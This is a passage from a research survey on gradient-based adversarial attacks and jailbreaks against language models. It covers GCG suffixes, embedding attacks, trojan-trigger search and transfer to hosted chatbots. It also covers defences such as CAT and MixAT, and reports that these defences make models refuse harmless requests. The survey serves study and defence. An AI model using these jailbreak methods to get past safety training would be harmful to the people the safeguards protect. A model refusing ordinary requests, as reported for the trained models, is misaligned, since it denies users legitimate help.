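A picture that looks the same keeps its label, so image researchers could treat visual similarity as sufficient. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that an adversarial text should also read naturally and keep its original label, besides fooling the classifier and resembling the original. Even a small edit, such as replacing "good" with "tolerable", can change a sentence's label. If the label didn't have to stay the same, attacks would be trivial, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" in a review or change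 the year in a passage that answers a question about a date.

Similarity scores can't show whether a text's original label is still correct after an attack, so Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the sentiment of texts from three attacks, including HotFlip and TextFooler. Although these attacks had avoided producing the most incoherent text, all three sometimes reversed the sentiment, which Xu and colleagues describe as a way to "cheat".

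Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so what has to stay the same depends on the attacker's purpose. They describe four possible constraints: meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated PDF may know it has been altered and not care, as long as the meaning is intact.

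Replacing a word can change the correct label even when the meaning stays the same. For example, if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks that substitute supposed synonyms, TextFooler and a genetic attack. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of real sentences and TextFooler's correctly judged whether a sentence was real or computer-altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

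The researchers next tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning. The stricter version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words, up from 0.5 in TextFooler. It also requires a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts and rejects any substitution that adds a grammatical error. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT.

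| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version | Stricter version without the word-similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The success rate fell by more than 70 points on every dataset, mainly because of the word-similarity rule. Removing the grammar check raised it by only about one point. Most of TextFooler's apparent strength came from substitutions that the stricter rules exclude. Some of those substitutions may have been harmless, since a threshold of 0.9 also rejects real synonyms, such as "good" and "fine", whose similarity in the toy vocabulary is 0.82. The low success rates apply only to synonym substitution, so BERT could still be vulnerable to paraphrases or misspellings.

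*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also found that four common ways of choosing substitutes often produced words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One cause is that a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attacks ignore which sense the sentence uses.

Attacks made of real words are not necessarily realistic either, because they can also change a text's correct label. A person can check for this by reading the substituted text, but not when the change is an embedding perturbation, such as "good" plus a vector of length 0.3. This makes it very hard to check the assumption that a small perturbation preserves meaning, which Zhu and colleagues relied on for FreeLB.

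### Free vectors as an ordinary input

In 2021, vectors that match no word became a normal way to control a language model. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) wanted to adapt GPT-2 to new tasks without storing a modified copy of the model for each one. They kept its weights fixed, put a short sequence of freely adjustable vectors, called the prefix, in front of the input, and trained only the prefix by gradient descent. The full method sets the prefix's vectors at every layer, which adds adjustable numbers equal to about 0.1% of the model's weight count.

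They also tried a simpler version that optimises only the input embeddings. They call it "strictly more expressive" than a prompt made of words, because the vectors it can use include every word's embedding. Zhu and colleagues had made almost the same argument for embedding adversaries. The argument holds fully for this version because no norm bound keeps the vectors near a particular word.

On a task that turns facts about restaurants into sentences, ten free input embeddings scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.2 and the full prefix 69.7. Li and Liang treat the input-embedding score as an upper limit for prompts made of words. The limit strictly holds only for the best possible fit to the training data, because an optimiser can miss the best vectors and a better fit can do worse on new examples.

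Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, showed that input embeddings alone are enough for a large model. Their method, prompt tuning, chooses a matrix of vectors P to maximise

log p(Y | [P; X]),

where X is the embedded input, Y is the desired output and [P; X] places one in front of the other. With T5, a model that treats every task as text generation, prompt tuning did worse than tuning all the weights at small sizes but matched it at 11 billion weights. A prompt of five vectors for that model contains only 20,480 numbers, and even a single vector gave strong results.

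The learned prompt vectors could not be translated into readable text. When Lester and colleagues initialized them with the embeddings of the task's labels, the nearest words usually remained those labels, but the researchers could not otherwise interpret the prompts. The vectors still reliably made the model perform the task, so a point between word embeddings can have a precise effect on a model even though it means nothing to a reader.

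Such vectors, or soft prompts, soon became a standard tool. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) both treat them as an established class of methods. An attacker can use the same objective with a harmful Y. But prompt tuning alone did not give outsiders access to the embedding layer. Li and Liang imagined a cloud service that keeps a separate prefix for each user, but those users could still send only text.

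### When the attacker runs the model

Outsiders gained that access when developers publicly released the weights of capable chat models. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) explained why researchers had ignored embedding attacks. Most wanted attacks that would also work on hosted models, which usually accept only text. Different models also have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation computed for one model can't be applied directly to another.

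They countered that many harmful uses don't require a hosted model. Someone who wants instructions for writing malware, or a large number of fake social-media accounts, can run a downloaded model privately and feed it any vectors. There is no reader to deceive, so the perturbation doesn't need a norm bound.

To test this, they optimised perturbations until Llama-2-7B-chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, began its answer with an agreeable phrase. This worked for every request in a standard set and took an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Not every answer was useful, because the model sometimes went on to repeat the phrase.

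Schwinn and colleagues also pointed out that a model that accepts images takes nearly continuous input from its users, and Carlini and colleagues had used this kind of input in 2023. Users of a hosted model can therefore influence the vectors that the language model receives, but only through the part of the system that processes images.

Jailbreaks also removed the requirement that had caused the most trouble for attacks on classifiers, which was to preserve the input's correct label. An attack on a film review fails if it changes whether the review is positive or negative, but a harmful request has no correct label, and the attacker judges success by the model's answer. If the attacker is also the only person who sees the input, none of the four constraints that Morris and colleagues describe has to apply.

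The input must still keep some of its meaning, because the answer must address the request. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the request intact and added optimised vectors after it, because they feared that perturbing the request would lower the quality of the answer.

Wrong labels are easy to count, but the new goal also made success harder to define because judges can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers studying attacks moved on to language models, where the problems are vaguer and harder to evaluate, before they had solved even the well-defined problem of small, norm-bounded perturbations.

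### Why not just fine-tune the model?

The access that embedding attacks require is another reason to doubt that they matter much. Anyone who can feed vectors into a downloaded model can also change its weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that such a person can remove a model's safety behaviour entirely, and that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough. Defences against this remain brittle, so attackers would still have an easy alternative if an open-weight model were protected only against embedding perturbations.

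In a 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues respond that embedding attacks require fewer resources than fine-tuning. They optimised one set of vectors on 130 harmful requests and tested it on the rest of the collection. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 iterations succeeded on 88.8% of these unseen requests. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90. It also needed less memory and no examples of harmful answers.

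These results show that the attack is practical, but it saves only a modest amount of compute because fine-tuning already takes little. The comparison covers one model and one fine-tuning recipe, and Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

Embedding attacks can also show what information a model retains, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone could type the input. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Asked directly, it answered 3.6% of their questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Their best embedding attack recovered correct answers to 30.9%, but that figure counts a question as answered if any of several attempts succeeds, while the direct figures allow one attempt per question. Sampling 100 answers per question without perturbation recovered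 27.8%, so most of the hidden information was accessible without an embedding attack.

An embedding attack also leaves the weights unchanged, so a defence that only makes harmful fine-tuning difficult may not stop it. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri (2026) still regard embedding perturbations as a major security risk.

Miyato and colleagues' objection that an attacker lacks access to the embeddings still holds for a hosted model that accepts only text. An attacker can compute a perturbation on a downloaded model but can't submit it to the hosted one, and replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens can destroy the effect, as it did in the attack on reasoning models. The attacker therefore has to find real tokens that work. This is easier in one respect than attacking a film-review classifier, because the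 tokens don't have to form a sensible sentence or preserve a label.

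## Which attack ideas passed into jailbreak research?

Jailbreak researchers adopted the token flip almost unchanged. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known automatic search for such inputs, differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which swaps it tests at each step. Relaxations did badly against chat models at first and became competitive only after researchers redesigned them. Jailbreak researchers also dropped the requirement that an altered text keep its meaning and correct label, and they often ignored fluency.

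### Searching backwards from an output

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find rare failures before a model's release, such as a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an insult. Their method, ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o that maximise

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x).

Here φ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the second term favours outputs that the model is likely to give.

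ARCA changes one token at a time. Like the trigger search and AutoPrompt, it ranks the vocabulary with a gradient estimate and then computes the exact objective for the best candidates. The earlier methods took the gradient at the token currently in place. ARCA puts several random tokens in that position, takes the gradient at each, and averages:

score(b) = v(b) · (g₁ + … + gₖ)/k.

Jones and colleagues expected the average gradient to describe the loss better across the whole vocabulary, because a single gradient becomes less reliable farther from the point where it is computed. In the toy vocabulary, the gradient at "good" is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives "awful" a score of 0.74 and "dull" 0.66. Suppose the gradient with "fine" in the same position is (−0.2, 1.0). The average is then (−0.5, 0.8), which gives "dull" the higher score, 0.54, and "awful" 0.42.

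ARCA's second change matters only when the search also chooses the output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones, but not how likely it was to follow the earlier ones, so it is zero for the last token. ARCA computes that likelihood exactly with one forward pass. When Jones and colleagues searched for non-toxic prompts with toxic outputs, ARCA found examples reliably, while AutoPrompt found none.

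They also fixed the output in advance and compared three methods on GPT-2. For toxic outputs of three tokens, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs, AutoPrompt in 29% and GBDA, which optimises a distribution over tokens, in 4%. These figures leave out outputs for which no method found a prompt. When the output was a US senator's name, ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%, while GBDA never exceeded 5%. With a fixed output, only ARCA's averaged gradient can explain its lead over AutoPrompt.

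### Rounding at every step

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, returned to nearest-word mapping and changed when it happens. Their method, PEZ, keeps a freely adjustable vector p for each token of a prompt. At every step it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the free vector:

p ← p − γ · g(nearest token to p),

where γ is the step size. Researchers who train networks with rounded weights had used the same device for years.

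Small moves add up in PEZ because it keeps the vector at its new position after each step. In the toy vocabulary, a step of 0.3 from "good" still maps to "good", so resetting the vector to the nearest word each time would erase the move. If an attacker uses PEZ to raise the loss, each gradient computed at "good" moves the vector by another 0.3. After three steps the nearest word is still "good", but after the fourth it is "dull", so the next gradient is computed at "dull".

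Wen and colleagues developed PEZ to find useful prompts, mostly for image generators, and it did this well. On film-review sentences, its prompts gave GPT-2 Large an accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for a variant of AutoPrompt and 80.8% with no optimised prompt. Free vectors reached 93.4%, so the restriction to real tokens lowered accuracy by about five points. The real tokens had the advantage of also working on other models. On OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another family, the PEZ prompts raised accuracy from 58.7% to 72.4%.

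### Old attacks on new chat models

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether the older text attacks could make chat models produce toxic phrases. They chose ARCA because it outperformed HotFlip and the trigger search, and GBDA because it was the leading relaxation. A chat program adds its own markers after the user's message, so the attacker doesn't control the last tokens before the answer. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker control those tokens, which makes the search much easier.

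The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the attacker could add up to 30 tokens after a question.

| Model | Training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No chat or safety training | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat training only | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 8% | 1% |

These results suggest that safety training protected Vicuna. But when the added tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded on only 2% of attempts with LLaMA and 6% with Vicuna. The attack was too weak in that position to reveal any benefit from safety training.

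Carlini and colleagues then checked directly whether the attacks were too weak. They used brute force on GPT-2 to find short inputs that produced a very unlikely token, so each test had a known solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to adjust, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%. Because these attacks missed most known solutions on GPT-2, their failure against a chat model can't show that the model is safe.

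Images gave a very different result. Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models that accept images by running projected gradient descent on the pixels of a random starting image, with practically no norm bound. Every attempt succeeded on all four models they tested, two of which were versions of the same system.

Some of these systems used the language model Vicuna, which the text attacks had hardly affected. Harmful vectors therefore existed and were easy to find, but this did not prove any real text would have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

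They used a crude measure of success, checking only whether the answer contained the toxic phrase. In a few cases Vicuna produced the phrase and then added that it was joking or that such language was inappropriate.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published an attack that confirmed the conjecture. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) leaves the harmful request as it is and optimises a string of tokens after it, the suffix. It minimises

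L = −log p(target | request and suffix),

where the target is an agreeable opening to the answer. If the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the probability of the whole target is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.0.

GCG uses HotFlip's gradient estimate and AutoPrompt's method of shortlisting tokens by gradient and then computing their true loss. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests candidate tokens only there. GCG makes a shortlist for every position, draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, computes the true loss for each, and makes the best swap.

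AutoPrompt and GCG use about the same compute per step if they test the same number of swaps, and Zou and colleagues compared them on that basis. They call the effect of GCG's "seemingly minor change", which is to consider swaps at every position instead of one, surprisingly large. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt makes no progress in a step when no swap at its chosen position helps, while GCG can make progress at another position.

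The table compares the four methods on two chat models. For "exact text", the model had to produce a given harmful string word for word. For "one request", the researchers optimised a separate suffix for each harmful request. For "new requests", they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others.

| Model | Attack | Exact text | One request | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
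| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, was enough to jailbreak Vicuna. GCG had an advantage over it on the harder tasks of producing an exact text and attacking Llama 2. GBDA and PEZ succeeded at most 11% of the time on any of these tasks.

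Success rates for getting a model to comply with requests are less certain than those for getting it to produce exact text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". This test can count a useless or confused answer as a success.

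Zou and colleagues write that AutoPrompt improved on HotFlip and that ARCA improved on AutoPrompt. They credit AutoPrompt with testing several candidates exactly, but the trigger search had already done so in 2019, and He and Glass in 2018. GCG extends AutoPrompt directly, rather than ARCA, and takes the gradient only at the current token. Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that considers all positions might do better still.

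GCG also used an idea from the trigger search, which had averaged its loss over a dataset to find one phrase for many inputs. Zou and colleagues summed the loss over many requests and several models, producing a suffix of ordinary tokens that anyone could type into a hosted system.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) tested suffixes optimised on small downloadable models against hosted chat models. At least one of several suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were between 0% and 8%. The GPT-3.5 rate may be high partly because the search used Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Longer optimisation eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, which suggests they were overfitting to the source models.

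### Relaxations that end at real tokens

GBDA and PEZ had failed so clearly that gradient descent on relaxed tokens looked like a dead end for jailbreaks. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues returned to it with a different relaxation. GBDA obtains its probabilities from a softmax, which never makes any of them exactly zero. Geisler and colleagues adjust the probabilities themselves and, after each gradient step, project them back to the nearest valid distribution:

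pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0).

Here s is the result of the gradient step, and the program sets ψ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the projected gradient descent used in image research, except that it projects onto the set of valid distributions instead of the set allowed by a norm bound.

If a step leaves the values 0.9 for "good", 0.1 for "fine", 0.5 for "dull" and −0.1 for "awful", the projection with ψ = 0.2 gives 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 0, removing "fine" and "awful". In one example on Falcon, a chat model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, the attack narrowed the choice to about ten tokens per position.

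A second projection limits how evenly the remaining probability can spread by capping 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.5 for an even mixture of two words, 0.42 for the mixture above and 0 for a single word. Lowering the cap pushes each position towards one real token. After every step, the program takes the most probable token at each position, runs the model on that text and saves the best text so far. The final result is therefore chosen by how well it works as real text.

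The table shows results on Vicuna with a time limit of 60 seconds per request.

| Attack | Success rate | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

Each GCG step is slow because it runs the model on many candidate texts. Projected gradient descent needs far more steps, but each takes little time. The times for projected gradient descent are averages over 25 requests attacked in parallel.

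Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation. Adding the second projection and letting the suffix change length lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.078. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.01, so these additions may have contributed little.

Geisler and colleagues also write that GBDA is "virtually unable to fool aligned LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with its 40% success rate in their own test. Zou and colleagues had measured 4% on Vicuna. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA before the comparison, so better tuning may explain much of the difference between the two rates. Their tests covered Vicuna and two versions of Falcon but not Llama 2, on which GBDA had failed completely and the search had been much harder for GCG.

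### A second comparison

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 offers a test of attack ideas outside jailbreaking. A trojan is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and triggered by a secret phrase. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, announced the contest in *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, which asked entrants to find such phrases in a language model.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition using a model that contained 1,000 secret phrases, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants knew all the outputs and the phrases for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining phrases. They received two scores from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful text when the model was given an entrant's phrases. The other, recall, measured how closely those phrases resembled the secret ones.

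| Method | Produces the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search of Wallace and colleagues | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The published version of GCG did hardly better than the relaxations, while the winning team's version almost always produced the output. How an algorithm is implemented can therefore matter more than which algorithm is used, and a low score for an untuned baseline is poor evidence that its central idea doesn't work.

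Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that the organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make triggers hard to find with standard methods such as PEZ and GCG. This may be one reason why ARCA outscored the published version of GCG in the contest.

Nobody recovered the secret phrases. The winning recall score was 0.167, no better than random text, which scores about 0.14 to 0.17 because some words match by chance. The winners had found other strings with the same effect. When an optimiser finds an input that produces the output, that input may not be the one a person put there. Maloyan and colleagues add that simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could also find strings that produced the outputs.

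### What jailbreak researchers dropped

GBDA's loss combines the attacker's goal, a wrong label, with terms for fluency and similarity to the original text. GCG's loss contains only the attacker's goal, which is an affirmative answer.

Attacks on classifiers had to stay close to the input's original meaning, but GCG's suffix can consist of any tokens. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) treats prompts as triggers for harmful answers rather than as "inputs whose semantics must be preserved".

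Hu and colleagues contrast two definitions of robustness: a robust classifier gives the same label when someone changes the input slightly, whereas a robust chat model avoids harmful answers whatever the input is. Zou and colleagues regard the second definition as the clearer test, because in principle no change to a prompt should make a model produce harmful content.

Fluency remained an option in jailbreak research. Jones and colleagues borrowed GBDA's fluency term when they wanted readable prompts, and Wen and colleagues used a similar term with PEZ. Most GCG suffixes are hard to read, though some contain phrases that seem to be requests for the response opening the attack targets. Straznickas and colleagues note that the Trojan Detection Challenge did not reward entrants for natural text.

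Zou and colleagues suspect that the old rules delayed the discovery of attacks like theirs. They write that "uninterpretable junk text is hardly meaningful" for someone trying to show that a text classifier is broken. Researchers may have carried this attitude over to chat models, where it no longer applied.

The new difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know in advance which words a harmful answer would contain. GCG and the attacks of Carlini and colleagues therefore target only the beginning of the answer and rely on the model to continue in the same way.

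The target is a stand-in for the real goal, so an attack can reach it and still fail. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make an agreeable first word more likely. The earlier attacks on text generators by He and Glass and by Wallace and colleagues already targeted whole sentences, but those models had no safety training to overcome.

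### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat GCG as the standard token-level attack. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "a representative token-level attack", and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses it as a baseline for a newer gradient-based method. That method broke most of 40 open-weight models from 12 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, although it was allowed unlimited optimisation rounds. Attackers can thus still use gradients to find jailbreaks in many models whose weights they have.

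Optimisation-based attacks are weaker against hosted systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, finds that they generally need access to weights or gradients and a lot of computation, and that they can transfer less well to models with a different design or tokeniser, to strongly aligned models and to closed models. Hu and colleagues measured transfer by optimising attacks on Llama 3 8B and trying them on five other models. GCG's prompts transferred much less often than those from a language model that works backwards from a harmful answer to a natural-sounding request.

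*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) replaces the gradient with a random local search that needs only the model's output scores. Adding up gradients from several models usually requires them to share a tokeniser, because each gradient value corresponds to a particular token. A search that compares only losses, however, can optimise one text against models with different vocabularies.

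## Did embedding adversarial training carry over to language-model safety?

Embedding adversarial training carried over to jailbreak defence, where it greatly reduced the success of several text attacks and required far less computation than training on text attacks. But models trained this way remained vulnerable to reworded requests and often refused harmless ones. Later methods reduced the vulnerability to rewording by combining embedding perturbations with rewritten text. Against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, six versions of the method did no better than training on simple text attacks.

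### A cheaper attack for the training loop

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, because every update changes the model's weak points. Text attacks make this slow. One such attack, GCG, runs the model on hundreds of candidate texts at each step. R2D2, a training method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, takes five GCG steps for every harmful request in a batch.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings instead, as Miyato and colleagues' method and FreeLB did with classifiers. By the paper's count, R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to compute one adversarial example, whereas ten gradient steps on the embeddings need 20. A complete R2D2 run takes about 166 million passes, and a run of the paper's main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes about 234,000.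 The paper reports an overall reduction of 299 times, but that figure is for CAPO, its other method, which needs more computation than CAT. R2D2 also ran for more steps with larger batches, so the fairest comparison is per example, where the reduction is about 128 times.

### Training a model to refuse under perturbation

CAT starts from a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

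δ = argmax log p(ŷ | x + δ), with no token's perturbation longer than ε.

Miyato and colleagues had set one bound for the whole text, whereas here each token has its own. For the models with 7 billion weights, ε is 5% to 7.5% of the average size of a token embedding. The training loss is

L(θ) = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ).

The first term makes the refusal more likely under the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ), without perturbations, to keep the model useful.

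If the perturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 50%, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, the sum falls to 0.11 − 4.61 = −4.50. The second term has no lower limit, and in early experiments it dominated training until models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a lower limit for it, −5 for most models.

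CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model p with the original model p₀:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)],

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the refusal has become about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the harmful answer, as in the original model. Pushing further raises the loss again, so the model has less reason to refuse everything.

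The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The test used 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a success rate.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
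| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings thus protected models against suffixes made of real tokens, which they had never seen in training. The perturbations were essential to this protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's fine-tuning without them, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points on both Phi-3-mini and the smaller Gemma-2B. However, CAT hardly changed PAIR's success rate on Mistral and did not change it at all on Phi-3-mini.

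An embedding attack without a norm bound still broke every trained model, so CAT does not stop someone who runs a downloaded model and feeds it vectors directly.

The R2D2 defence overfit badly to the style of its training data. Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story", because the harmful requests in the training set were also commands, but it would explain how to build a bomb if the request began "Could you please". It answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands, while Zephyr trained with CAT answered nearly all of them. CAT also caused some needless refusals. On 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

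### Combining perturbations with rewritten requests

Small perturbations to a request's embeddings do not cover thorough rewordings of it. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model rewrite the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. It uses rewritten requests in half of the training batches and the originals in the rest.

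Dékány and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, which counts a model as failing on a request if any of several attacks succeeds. The table compares this measure with the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that each model answered. Cautious models tend to refuse these requests.

| Model | Adversarial training | Broken by any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 98.8% |
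| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewritten text only | 77.5% | 94% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten text only | 70% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25% | 40% |

CAT looks much weaker on this measure because attacks that reword a request succeed where GCG fails. A Zephyr model trained only on rewritten requests resisted most rewordings, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. When training combined CAT with rewritten requests but left those requests unperturbed, attacks succeeded on 22.5% of requests on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Perturbing the rewritten requests as well helped further, but by only three requests out of 40 on Zephyr and five on Llama 3.

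The gain is less impressive given the refusals of harmless requests in the last column. Llama 3 trained with MixAT refused 60% of these requests, and a model that refuses so much will also resist many attacks. On both models, training on text alone caused far fewer of these refusals than either method that used embedding perturbations.

MixAT cost about $11 to train on Zephyr, compared with $20 for CAT, mainly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG suffixes lowered the share of broken requests to 7.5% but raised the cost to about $80, so GCG was still too expensive to use freely.

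### Covering more of the requests people might make

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods search thoroughly around each request but cover too few requests. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so can write prompts that could have led to a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. They then ran CAT on these prompts without a norm bound, so only the number of steps limited the size of the perturbation. Researchers working on classifiers had also found that wider bounds could give better protection against text attacks.

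The table shows success rates on 100 requests to Llama 3 8B. "Random edits" is an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, and "inpainting" uses prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
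| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT has by far the lowest overall rate, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the inpainting attack, which produces its prompts the same way as DAT's training data. Against the other attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT. The row for generated prompts alone is better evidence that embedding perturbations help. Random edits succeeded on 88% of requests without the perturbations and on none with them. DAT and CAT each answered 46.4% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 66% for the original model.

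The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour stopped 39% of inpainting attacks, while training on a single effective prompt stopped 46% and training on the 16 most effective stopped 78%.

### Giving hard examples more weight

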